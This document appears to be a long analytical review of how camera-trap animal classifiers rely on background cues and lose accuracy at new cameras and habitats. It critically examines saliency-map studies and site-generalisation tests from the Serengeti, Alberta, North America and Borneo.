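The study reports that palms appear behind most porcupines but not how often they appear in images without porcupines, so readers can't calculate the likelihood ratio for palms as a sign of porcupines.

The study's largest gap is that it did not test the network at unseen cameras. It shows an association inside the model but doesn't measure how much accuracy the association would lose at new sites. The loss could be small if quills are enough to identify porcupines in most pictures, and large if they aren't. The drop in accuracy at new sites in the Caltech data makes some loss plausible, but that was a different network in a different landscape. The researchers thought that the association "can well disappear if additional cameras are used", which is reasonable, but they did not test this either.

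### Vegetation in Senegal

In *Animal Localization in Camera-Trap Images with Complex Backgrounds*, Singh, Lindshield and colleagues (2020) tested models on images from new sites, which the Gorongosa study lacked. They used 1,500 images of 17 species from two cameras in Niokolo-Koba National Park in Senegal, where dense vegetation hides many of the animals. Models trained on the Serengeti or Caltech images performed poorly on these images. Using Grad-CAM, the team found that the models had focused on "inappropriate areas such as the dense vegetation and not the animals".

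The paper prints none of these maps, does not count how many highlighted vegetation, and gives no accuracy for the borrowed models. The vegetation may have misled the models, or they may have failed to find a camouflaged animal, perhaps of a species absent from their training data. In the second case, the maps would have highlighted vegetation because it filled most of the frame. Maps for the pictures that the models classified correctly would help distinguish these explanations.

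To remedy this, they used robust principal component analysis to locate the animal by separating it from the fixed scene. The method splits a stack of pictures from one camera into what they all share and what differs. Adding five empty frames with similar lighting to stacks of 15 animal pictures raised the average overlap with human-drawn boxes from 55% to 65%. They did not test whether this would help a classifier name more animals correctly, which they left for later work. That test would have given better evidence about the role of the vegetation than the maps do.

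### Can a map reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

The best-known case for such maps is the husky and wolf experiment that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled an animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

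They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and answered again after seeing the same pictures with explanations, which displayed only the regions that had mattered most. (The explanations came from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture.)

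| Students, out of 27 | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

This is a large change, but the conditions made the cue easy to spot. The researchers had planted a single, nearly perfect cue, and twelve students had already guessed it from the two errors. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Nobody saw a sound classifier either, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the same explanations would lead people to reject a good one.

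Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which nobody had planted the cue. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it scored only 82% on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the team to suspect that the network was using gender. They checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. The team already had reason to look for a problem because the first score was disappointing, but nothing in the porcupine score suggested one.

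#### Maps that ignore the model

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the network it is supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. Random weights contain no information about animals, so a map that stays the same can't show what the trained network had learned. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

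Plain Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, with maps that hardly changed however much of the network the team scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. On one of the measures of visual similarity, however, plain Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

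The Gorongosa saliency maps were made with Guided Grad-CAM, which might highlight a nyala's stripes whether or not the network used them, because they are among the sharpest edges in the picture. The maps' agreement with the human feature lists is also weaker evidence, since people tend to pick high-contrast markings too. The palm result is better supported because it came from the Grad-CAM weights and the neurons' own responses, without guided backpropagation.

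Passing the 2018 randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, but researchers sometimes treat it as stronger evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer type of image classifier, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong place. A more direct check is to mask one patch of the picture at a time and record how much the score changes. When Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 images, the rank correlation with Grad-CAM was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement, which was higher than for the rival methods but still low.

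#### Cues planted without telling the user

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder problem of cues that the user doesn't know about in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in one class: a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. In clean networks, adding the cue switched fewer than 10% of images.

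The four saliency methods, which included guided backpropagation but not Grad-CAM, highlighted the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it. On the dog pictures, the similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for the networks that relied on it and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that ignored it. All four methods had trouble with the blur.

The team then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some had heard about possible spurious cues and others had not. Among those who had not, the median rating for a network that relied on a spurious cue was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps, an improvement but not a rejection. Among those who had, saliency maps led to a median of 4 for the clean network and 3 for the faulty one, which is also not a rejection. The only group to reject the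 faulty network, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and used a method that measures how much the output is affected by a concept the user defines in advance.

Camera traps are easier in one respect, because a camera's background is present in every picture it takes, whereas part of the 2022 analysis assumes that the user only has images without the cue. They are harder in another, because some cues, such as the colour of a flash or the haze of a dirty lens, are spread over the whole picture, much like the blur. A map of important regions can mark a palm, which occupies one part of the frame, but it can't display these cues well.

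Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations hold more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained another program to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. On simple drawings of shapes, this program was right for 72% to 83% of saliency maps from networks not used in its training, depending on the cue, where guessing would give 50%. But they trained it separately for each cue, on networks already known to rely on that cue. To use it at Gorongosa, someone would first have had to suspect palms and then build dozens of classifiers that relied on them.

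The ranking of neurons can reveal a cue such as palms without anyone having to think of it first. It reduced 111,467 images to five neurons for each of 20 species and nine patches for each neuron, 900 patches in all, which a person who knows the animals could look through in an afternoon. This makes it a quick way to find candidate cues for experiments that alter the background. We don't know how many cues it misses. A cue spread thinly over many neurons might never reach the top five, and a tint would leave no recognisable patch. Measuring how many it misses would require deliberately training a camera-trap classifier to rely on known cues, using the approach Ribeiro and colleagues took with snow, and showing the patches to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

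## Tests at other sites in Alberta and across North America (2018–2020)

The Gorongosa team never tested its network at a new camera. Between 2018 and 2020, several other groups tested trained classifiers at places outside their training data, where the classifiers identified the species correctly in 36% to 91% of images. The groups split and scored their images differently, so both the high and the low figures are hard to interpret.

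### The Serengeti benchmark

The best-known score of the period came from testing networks on images from the same cameras that had supplied their training data. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) trained nine networks on Snapshot Serengeti, whose 225 cameras had produced 3.2 million images of 48 species. On a test set labelled by experts, the best single network was 93.8% accurate, and averaging the predictions of all nine raised accuracy to 94.9%. Teams of human volunteers scored 96.6%.

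The researchers put each burst entirely in either the training set or a test set, but they do not describe splitting the data by camera. There were 301,400 triggers that caught an animal, or about 1,340 per camera, and 3,800 triggers in the expert-labelled test, or about 17 per camera. Unless those 3,800 came from a few unusual cameras, nearly every test picture showed a scene that also appeared in hundreds of training pictures.

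The team used the score to estimate how much labelling the networks could save on pictures from the same 225 cameras, which is a fair use of it. If a network labels only the images it is more than 43% confident about and leaves the rest to people, it can handle 97.2% of the animal pictures at the volunteers' level of accuracy. Three quarters of all images are empty, and the team assumed that another network could remove those. That would bring the total to 99.3% of the data and save over 17,000 hours of labelling.

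The 43% threshold might not work at a new camera. A network that relies partly on the scene can mislabel images there with high confidence, and those errors would pass the threshold without human review.

Norouzzadeh and colleagues also drew small random sets of images from the Serengeti data to estimate how much of their work small projects could automate. A network could automate 41% of the work with 1,500 labelled images and 91% with 50,000. But the simulation reproduces only a small project's shortage of images, not its shortage of camera sites, because a random draw of 1,500 images can include most of the 225 cameras, whereas a real project of that size might have a dozen.

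### Every animal a kori bustard

An early attempt to use these networks in another park failed completely. Talia Speaker, then a biology student, describes it on WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology. Speaker had more than 111,000 unsorted images from Lake Manyara National Park, about 170 km from the Serengeti. The animals were almost the same, and only the kori bustard, a large bird, appeared in the Serengeti data but not in the Lake Manyara pictures.

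Speaker and a computer science student moved the Norouzzadeh team's code from the Torch framework to PyTorch. The network that separates animals from empty frames then classified 96% of a sample of 50 images correctly, but the species network labelled every animal a kori bustard.

Reliance on the background is a poor explanation of this result, even though the park's scenery was new. A classifier that relies on the scene should make different mistakes in woodland than on open grass. When every picture gets the same label, the output hardly depends on the picture at all. Software faults can easily cause this, for example if the last layer's weights fail to load or the pixel values reach the network on the wrong scale. A scrambled list of species names would instead produce labels that were wrong but varied. The success of the animal-or-empty network suggests that the steps the two networks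 shared were sound, but each network had its own weights to convert.

Running the converted network on Serengeti pictures with known labels would have been a good check. If it had labelled those as kori bustards too, the fault would have been in the software. Speaker doesn't mention such a run, and the troubleshooting, in which Norouzzadeh took part, never found the cause. Norouzzadeh's team later tried a newer version of the models, written for a third framework, on "a handful of images" from Lake Manyara, and it got just under 70% right. That also points towards a software fault, though the sample was small and the models had changed as well as the code.

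The same control is worth running whenever a classifier fails at a new site. The failure is only weak evidence about backgrounds until someone has confirmed that the installed model still gets its original score on the original images.

### Thirty-six sites in Alberta

Schneider and colleagues ran a much more systematic test. Parks Canada gave them 47,279 images from 36 sites in Alberta, which ranged across dense forest, riversides, cliff sides and open plains. The images fell into 55 classes, including hikers, vehicles and a class for the 9,039 images with no animal. The team trained six networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, and also combined their votes in an ensemble.

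For the seen-site test, they divided the images at random. For the unseen-site test, they used fivefold cross-validation by site. They divided the list of sites into five blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each block once. Each round tested on about seven new sites.

| Network | Accuracy, seen sites | Accuracy, unseen sites | F1, seen sites | F1, unseen sites |
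|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 95.6% | 68.7% | 0.794 | 0.698 |
| Xception | 95.4% | 68.5% | 0.786 | 0.646 |
| InceptionV3 | 94.0% | 65.1% | 0.756 | 0.655 |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.1% | 64.3% | 0.754 | 0.653 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 92.9% | 63.5% | 0.724 | 0.654 |
| NASNetMobile | 91.0% | 63.7% | 0.714 | 0.678 |
| Ensemble | 95.9% | 71.2% | 0.812 | 0.708 |

Every network lost between 26 and 30 percentage points of accuracy at unseen sites, so the drop was not specific to one design. The scores at those sites were still far above the roughly 19% that a program would get if it labeled every image "no animal".

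#### Bursts on both sides of the split

The Parks Canada cameras took five images per trigger, one second apart, and the random split ignored this. If each image goes into training with probability p, a test image has at least one of its four companions in training with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴

The paper gives p as 90%, which makes the result 99.99%. Its counts for each species add up to 44,855 training images and 2,424 test images, which puts p closer to 95% and the result even higher. Almost every test image from a full burst therefore had at least one near-copy in the training set, and usually three or four.

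The seen-site accuracy of 95.6% is therefore probably too high, though we don't know by how much. DenseNet201's error rose about sevenfold, from 4.4% at seen sites to 31.3% at unseen ones. In the Caltech study, which didn't split bursts between training and test images, error on whole images only doubled. The comparison is loose because the animals, networks and landscapes differed, but it is consistent with leakage through bursts having pushed Schneider and colleagues' seen-site error close to zero. Outsiders can't run the missing test on seen sites with bursts kept whole, because the pictures include people's faces and are covered by a nondisclosure agreement.

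The leak doesn't affect the unseen-site score of 68.7%, so readers can use that score to estimate how these networks would do at a new camera in Alberta, without considering the gap.

Schneider and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labelled images per species, a guideline ecologists might use, but they base it on results from the same random split. In those results, DenseNet201's recall averaged 0.97 for classes above that number, 0.87 for those with 500 to 999 images and 0.75 for those with fewer. The guideline does not distinguish the number of images from the number of encounters or places. A thousand images taken in bursts of five come from only 200 triggers, perhaps at three or four cameras.

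#### Species missing from training

Some species, such as Canada geese, appeared at only a few of the 36 sites. When all of those sites fell into the test block, the network had no training pictures of the species and could not classify it correctly. Schneider and colleagues rotated the blocks partly to deal with this problem. Rotation keeps one unlucky split from deciding the result, but it can't help with a species that appears at only one site, because that species is missing from training whenever it is tested.

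Errors of this kind are unrelated to background cues, but they probably explain less than half of the loss. The 41 classes with fewer than 500 training images make up about 8.5% of all the images, so misclassifying all of them at new sites would have lowered accuracy by roughly 8.5 points at most. The rest of the 27-point loss must have come from more common species, unless one of those was also confined to a few neighbouring sites on the list. The paper reports results by species only for seen sites, so readers can't check this.

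#### Why F1 fell so little

DenseNet201 lost 28% of its accuracy but only 12% of its F1 score, perhaps partly because F1 gives rare classes more weight. The F1 score for seen sites appears to be macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, since it almost matches DenseNet201's average recall across the 55 classes (0.796). The 41 rare classes would therefore carry 75% of the weight. The eight most common classes, which include white-tailed deer, elk and empty frames, would carry about 15% but supply 82% of the images.

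If recall and F1 fell by 0.30 for those eight classes at new sites and stayed the same for all the others, accuracy would drop by about 25 points and average F1 by only 0.04. An uneven drop like this could produce the pattern in the table, but only if the networks classified the rare classes almost as well at new sites as at familiar ones. That would be strange, since the networks had the fewest pictures of those classes, from the fewest places.

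The set of classes in the average may also have changed. A block of seven sites will lack many of the 55 classes, and the average depends on how classes with no test images are scored. Suppose 30 classes are present, each with an F1 of 0.70. The average is 0.70 if the absent classes are left out, 0.38 if they count as zero and 0.84 if they count as perfect. Schneider and colleagues don't state which rule they used, while Fergus states that the British test averages only over species that are present.

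The table hints that something like this happened. At seen sites, F1 is 0.15 to 0.21 below accuracy for every network, as expected when rare classes do badly. At unseen sites, the two are within about 0.04 of each other. This would happen if most rare classes had dropped out of the average, or if the team had weighted each class by its number of images. Either way, the two F1 columns probably don't measure the same thing, and the small fall in F1 is not evidence that rare species were easy to recognise at new sites.

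#### What caused the drop

Schneider and colleagues write that the fall in accuracy "likely arises from overfitting", in which the networks recognise some classes only against backgrounds seen in training. They did not test this explanation, and lighting, camera angle, distance and the local mix of species changed along with the background. Their cameras also covered very different habitats, unlike the Caltech cameras, which makes reliance on background a more plausible explanation but strengthens the other explanations too.

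Their advice doesn't depend on the cause. They ask every ecological paper on image recognition to report both a seen-site score and a cross-validated unseen-site score, and they advise some scepticism about high scores reported without the unseen-site test.

### One outside dataset or four

The main earlier test at a new location had a more encouraging result. *Machine learning to classify animal species in camera trap images* (Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network trained on more than three million images was 98% accurate within the United States and 82% accurate on about 5,900 Canadian images. Schneider and colleagues point out that the Canadian test covered four species at a single new location, and suggest that the network's many training backgrounds also helped. The four species, moose, cattle, elk and wild pigs, are large and fairly easy to tell apart.

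The Alberta results give a rough estimate of how much a classifier's accuracy at one site can differ from its average. DenseNet201's accuracy varied between the five rounds with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and each round pooled about seven sites. If sites vary independently and count equally, the standard deviation for a single site is about 5.7 × √7, or 15 points. A score of 82% at one new site would then be unsurprising whether the classifier averages 70% or 95% across sites.

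A successor to the 2019 network showed the same problem on a larger scale. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained it on images from 18 studies in ten states and released it as MLWIC2, a free R package. Cattle made up 51% of the original 6.3 million images, so the team capped each species at 100,000 images per location, which left 2.98 million. They trained the network on a random 90% of these and tested it on the other 10%. It labeled 96.8% of the test images correctly, choosing among 58 kinds of animal or object and "empty". They then tested it on four datasets from elsewhere.

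| Test images | Number of images | First answer correct | Correct answer among first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24-Detection (United States) | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri Camera Traps | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

A team that tested only on the Saskatchewan images would have reported a loss of under six points, while a team that tested only on the Missouri images would have reported a loss of 60. The abstract gives the Canadian result first but also includes the full range. The paper advises many users to train new models on their own sites.

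Tabak and colleagues suggest that the network did well in Saskatchewan because its training images showed each species against many backgrounds, from cameras set up in different ways. This variety can't be the whole explanation, because the same network did badly on the other three datasets. Saskatchewan was the only one of the four datasets that came from the study's own contributors, so its cameras or labelling rules may have been closer to those of the training studies.

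#### Matching the labels

Some of the low scores may have little to do with the change of location. Beery and colleagues had warned in 2019 that accuracy can collapse in a new region because of unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. The Caltech collection contains domestic cats, but MLWIC2's network has no class for them. If the team kept the cat pictures in the test, each one counted as an error regardless of what the network had learned about backgrounds. The Caltech labels also include broad groups such as "deer" and "bird", while the network has separate classes for mule deer and white-tailed deer, and for crows, ravens and jays, so someone has to decide which answers count as matches.

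Such decisions can change a score as much as a new site does. Fergus found that DeepFaune, a classifier from a French consortium, scored 56.5% on a set of British images when it had to name the exact species, and 91.4% on the same images when broader labels from its own list, such as "squirrel", counted as correct.

The last column of the table gives some evidence on this. In Missouri, the correct answer was often among the network's next four guesses, which suggests confusion between similar animals or a misleading influence from the background. In about 35% of the pictures, though, it wasn't among the top five guesses out of 59 classes. Missing classes would produce such errors, as would animals too small or dark to recognise.

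An external test set can also contain images from the training data. Fergus checked 21,640 images from a British citizen-science archive, collected separately from the training data, and found that 1,039 were exact copies of images in the training archive. The copies came from 25 of the 51 known contributors. The check detected only identical files, so resized copies could have remained. Such overlap raises a test score and mismatched labels lower it, but neither effect is visible in the final percentage.

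#### Is there an animal at all?

Tabak and colleagues trained a second network whose only task was to separate images with animals from empty frames. It scored 97.3% on images withheld from training, 94.1% in the Serengeti, 93.9% in New Zealand and 90.6% in South Africa. Its score fell by only three to seven points on other continents, even though many of the species there were absent from its training images.

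The result agrees with the Caltech finding that detectors lose less performance than species classifiers at new sites. But an animal-or-empty network could learn a different kind of site cue, because some cameras produce many more empty frames than others. The percentages should also be compared with the accuracy of a program that always answers "empty". Three quarters of the triggers in the full Serengeti collection caught no animal, so that program would be 75% accurate on a test set with the same balance.

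Tabak and colleagues propose that ecologists use a classifier's measured error rates to account for wrong labels in their occupancy estimates. This is sensible if the rates were measured on images similar to the project's own. A project that used the rates from the random 10% would expect about 3% of the species labels to be wrong, but 44% were wrong on the Caltech images.

### How many sites are enough?

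To see whether more varied training data helps, Tabak and colleagues trained additional networks on 1, 3, 6 and more of their datasets, up to all 18, and tested each on the outside images. Accuracy rose with the number of datasets. In the Caltech study, by contrast, going from 2 to 10 training sites made no difference at unseen sites.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams varied different things. Beery and colleagues plotted the error for each class against its number of training images, with a separate line for each number of sites, so they were in effect testing whether ten sites are better than two for the same number of images. In the MLWIC2 test, each added dataset brought more images, more sites and probably more species, so a network trained on one study may do badly in Saskatchewan simply because that study had no moose.

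The units also differ. Each of the 18 datasets is a whole study with its own habitat and way of mounting cameras, and some probably contain dozens of sites, whereas the ten Caltech sites all came from one region. The Caltech test also used crops, which removed most of the scenery, while MLWIC2's network classified whole images. If new sites help mainly by breaking the correlation between scenery and species, they should help a classifier that uses whole images more than one that uses crops.

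A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of sites for each species may matter more than the total. Suppose a network can detect 1,000 features of a scene, such as a leaning trunk or a pale rock, and each is present at any site with probability 1/2, regardless of the animals. If a species is photographed at k training sites, those sites will all share an average of 1,000 / 2ᵏ features by accident. That is 250 features for a species at two sites, about 31 at five, and about one at ten. A rare species can therefore have many accidental cues even in a collection with hundreds of cameras. The calculation is simplified, since neighbouring sites look alike and a feature can be useful without being present at every site. More cameras also won't remove background cues that reflect a species' true preference for a habitat.

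Tabak and colleagues were encouraged that six of the 11 animal classes with fewer than 2,000 training images had recall above 95% on the random 10%. Prairie chickens, with 815 images, had a recall of 1.00, while raccoons, with 51,439, had 0.90. The team suggests that small labelled datasets may be enough. But some of the rare animals may have come from only one or two studies, in which case the model could have identified them from the scenery or from a neighbouring frame of the same burst in the training set. Recall for the same species at new sites would help distinguish these explanations.

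Schneider and colleagues proposed repeating their site-by-site test on smaller and smaller portions of Snapshot Serengeti to find out how many backgrounds a classifier needs. A clear answer would require removing cameras while keeping the number of pictures of each species the same, and running the test on both whole images and crops. If accuracy on whole images kept rising with the number of cameras while accuracy on crops levelled off early, both the Caltech and the MLWIC2 results would make sense, and scenery would be the likely reason.

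## From intact to logged forest in Borneo (2023)

*Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more varied training images help a classifier by drawing a fixed number of images from more and more kinds of forest. The cameras were in Malaysian Borneo, where logging had left forest in very different states, so the results are also relevant to how a classifier performs when the vegetation changes.

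### Five grades of forest

The cameras belonged to the Stability of Altered Forest Ecosystems (SAFE) Project, which studies how logging and oil palm plantations affect wildlife. Between 2011 and 2018, 681 camera deployments produced 753,442 images. Fieldworkers graded the vegetation within 5 m of each sampling point. Norman, in *Evaluating camera trap data for studying spatiotemporal avoidance and predation*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, defines the grades:

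| Grade | Vegetation |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed forest | High, continuous canopy of old trees, with sparse plants below |
| Disturbed forest | Broken canopy, mostly of fast-growing pioneer trees |
| Heavily disturbed forest | Dense scrub, vines or climbing bamboo under a low, heavily broken canopy |
| Herbaceous scrub | Herbs, vines and shrubs, with no trees over 3 m except oil palms |
| Open area | Grasses and small shrubs, typically on logging roads |

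Each trigger produced a burst of ten images, and the team put every burst entirely in either training or testing. They left out empty frames and images with more than one species. In a preliminary test at cameras already seen in training, three networks each classified about 73% of images correctly across 51 classes. Norman's appendix shows that one of them, Inception-v3, classified all of its training images correctly but only 72–73% of the validation images. Changing the strength of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, made almost no difference.

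The habitat tests used Inception-v3 and divided the images in two ways. The event split put 90% of bursts in the training set and 10% in the test set, so the same cameras supplied both. The camera split held out 10% of the cameras in each grade. Both splits used 14 classes that occurred in all five grades.

Within each split, the team trained a network on every combination of grades, 31 in all. Each network was trained on as many images as the smallest single-grade training set contained, drawn evenly from the grades in the combination. A network trained on four grades therefore had about a quarter as many images from each grade as a network trained on that grade alone.

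### New cameras and new habitats

The table gives the average F1 scores on whole images.

| Grades in training | Event split, seen grades (seen cameras) | Camera split, seen grades (new cameras) | Camera split, unseen grades (new cameras) | Event split, unseen grades (new cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
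| 4 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

When a classifier was trained on one grade of forest, testing it on new cameras in the same grade lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.32. Testing it on new cameras in an unseen grade lowered F1 slightly further, to 0.27. Some new cameras may have been only 23 m from a training camera, since that was the distance between sampling points within a plot. Most of the loss therefore came from differences between neighbouring cameras, such as the scene, the angle or the animals that pass.

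The two splits used different test images, which complicates the comparison. Images from an unseen grade always come from new cameras, even in the event split, so the last two columns measure the same kind of change in both splits. The event split scored 0.04 to 0.08 higher there, which suggests that the camera split had a harder test. This difference accounts for only a small part of the fall from 0.77 to 0.32.

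The smaller difference between 0.32 and 0.27 is less secure, because the held-out cameras gave some species very few test images. They averaged 500 images of sambar deer each in disturbed forest but only one each in herbaceous scrub. With 14 classes, a single species whose F1 drops from 0.7 to zero lowers the score on that test by 0.05. The team also trained each network only once because of the computing time. Scores were lower on unseen grades in all four rows, but the rows share the same test images.

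The difference also can't be attributed to vegetation alone, because a change of grade could also mean a change of place. The undisturbed forest was mostly in a separate conservation area, and the coordinates in *Downsized camera trap images for automated classification* (2022), the public release of the study's images, span about 75 km from west to east. The team limited the effect of species mix by using only species found in every grade, and a separate check on the most common species gave similar results.

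#### More variety from the same number of images

Adding grades of forest to the training set raised the F1 score at new cameras, even in grades the set already included. The score in those grades rose from 0.32 with one grade to 0.44 with four and 0.47 with all five, although the networks had fewer training images of the forest they were tested in.

One likely reason is that images from four grades come from more cameras, and so show more scenes and angles, than images from one. Mixing grades may also have given the network more examples of species that were rare in one grade but common in another, since the team let the number of images per species vary. Comparing training sets from one grade and from several, with the same number of cameras and the same number of images per species, would separate these effects.

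Either way, the result supports the team's advice that small projects should add labelled images from other surveys in similar habitat. It also differs from the Caltech result, in which accuracy on cropped images stopped improving after two training sites.

### Cropping out the forest

The team then ran the images through MegaDetector, a general animal detector, and trained new networks on the cropped detections. If an image had several detections, they kept the one with the highest confidence score.

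| Test | Whole images | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Event split, seen cameras | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Event split, unseen grade | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Camera split, new cameras in seen grades | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Camera split, unseen grade | 0.41 | 0.73 |

(The unseen-grade scores are for training on the other four grades. The scores in the first and third rows are for training on all five, except the 0.74, which is for four.)

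In the camera split, cropping raised F1 in unseen grades from 0.41 to 0.73. F1 for new cameras was 0.77 when all five grades were in training, so an unfamiliar kind of forest lowered F1 only slightly once the network had crops and varied training data. A network trained on crops from a single grade scored 0.62 in unseen grades, so variety in the training data still mattered.

The event split better measures how much cropping narrowed the gap between seen and new cameras, because each grade's test images stayed the same whether or not the network had trained on that grade. On whole images, F1 was 0.74 when the network had trained on the grade and 0.49 when it hadn't. On crops, the scores were 0.87 and 0.84, so the gap shrank from 0.25 to about 0.03.

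Comparing 0.87 with the camera split's 0.77 gives a larger remaining gap of 0.10. But the camera split also scored 0.11 lower than the event split on unseen grades, where both tests used new cameras, so differences between the two sets of test images could account for the whole gap.

#### Why the gap survived in the Caltech data

The two studies found similar losses on whole images. If the shortfall from a perfect F1 score is treated as error, the Borneo error nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.51, and the Caltech error slightly more than doubled. On crops, the Borneo error rose by only 23%, from 0.13 to 0.16, or by 77%, to 0.23, if one uses the camera split's F1 score of 0.77. The Caltech error on crops rose by 140%.

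Some of the contrast may come from comparing F1 with top-1 error, and some from differences in the boxes. People drew the Caltech boxes, including those around barely visible animals, whereas the Borneo comparison left out every image in which the detector found nothing. This removed some of the hardest images from both seen and new cameras.

The cameras are a more interesting explanation. SAFE used one model, usually mounted 30 cm above the ground, while the Caltech cameras varied in type and flash. Cropping doesn't remove these differences, so crops from a new SAFE camera probably resembled the training crops more closely than in the Caltech study. SAFE also had hundreds of deployments, while the Caltech study had ten training sites. Retraining on Borneo crops from only ten cameras would show how much the number of cameras mattered, and the public images come with the split labels and code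 needed to try it.

The Borneo result is better evidence of reliance on background than the Caltech one. Cropping reduced the shortfall by about half at seen cameras and by more than two thirds in unseen grades. The larger benefit in unseen grades points to misleading scenery, and the Caltech data showed no such difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because cropping also brings near and distant animals to the same size, which removes some of the variation between cameras in how far away the animals are.

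#### The animals that the detector missed

MegaDetector found nothing in 10,341 of about 190,000 images in which people had seen an animal or a person. Most of these showed a subject entering or leaving the frame, with perhaps only a tail or part of a leg in view. Norman's appendix gives the misses for each class:

| Class | Share of images missed |
|---|---|
| Pangolin | 18% |
| Long-tailed giant rat | 18% |
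| Human | 16% |
| Malayan porcupine | 7% |
| Bearded pig | 4% |
| Red muntjac | 2% |

To estimate performance in real use, the team put the missed images back into the camera-split test and counted each one as an error for the crop classifier. Its top-1 accuracy fell by 5%, compared with 1% for the whole-image classifier, which could still be run on those images.

That loss is modest compared with the gain in F1, but it would be larger in a survey of pangolins than in a survey of muntjacs. A missed frame matters less if the detector finds the same animal in another frame of the burst. The team also found that a classifier trained on crops did much worse on whole images, so a project that adopts crops has to run the detector on every image it collects afterwards.

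### When the forest changes in front of a fixed camera

Ecologists often leave cameras in place for years to learn how wildlife responds to change. Logging can turn a dim, open forest floor into a bright one tangled with vines, so the camera that supplied the training images then photographs a scene that looks different from them. Norman and colleagues conclude that ecologists should not treat a classifier as static and may need to retrain it as the habitat changes.

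Their evidence for this is indirect, because they compared different places in different conditions rather than following one place before and after logging. The average for unseen grades also combines networks trained on intact forest and tested on scrub with networks trained on scrub and tested on intact forest.

Jeon and colleagues did follow fixed cameras, and found that retraining can lower accuracy. At 20 cameras, they repeatedly retrained BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on a very wide range of species, on all the labelled crops collected so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Accuracy averaged over species fell from 75.8% for the original model to 53.2% after retraining. A method that adjusted fewer weights and corrected for rare species reached 82.2%. The same method reached 90.4% when trained on images from every period, including those it would be tested on.

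The last gap is consistent with changes in vegetation and species mix, but the better-scoring model also had more training data. Ordinary retraining on images from all periods still gave worse results than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras, so changes over time were not the only problem. The researchers attribute this to scarce and uneven data, with two species typically supplying about 71% of a camera's images.

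#### A decline that never happened

Suppose 1,000 muntjacs pass a group of cameras in the year before logging and 1,000 in the year after. A classifier trained on the earlier images has a recall of 80% in the intact forest and 50% in the logged forest. It records 800 muntjacs in the first year and 500 in the second, a fall of 37.5%, even though the same number passed the cameras.

Poor recall alone would not produce the false trend. If the classifier had found only half the muntjacs in both years, the totals would have been 500 and 500. The trend appears because the classifier's error rate changes at the same time as the habitat. An ecologist expects a real effect at that point, and so has least reason to doubt an apparent one.

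A real effect can disappear in the same way. According to Norman, earlier SAFE work found that mammals were 28% more abundant in logged forest than in old-growth forest. A classifier with 80% recall in old-growth forest and 62.5% recall in logged forest would have recorded no difference.

Occupancy estimates are less sensitive to lost recall, because one correct label is enough to show that a species uses a site. If muntjacs pass each of 60 sites three times and the classifier's errors are independent, it detects them at 59 or 60 sites with 80% recall and at 52 or 53 with 50% recall. Occupancy models also use repeated surveys to estimate how often a species goes undetected where it is present.

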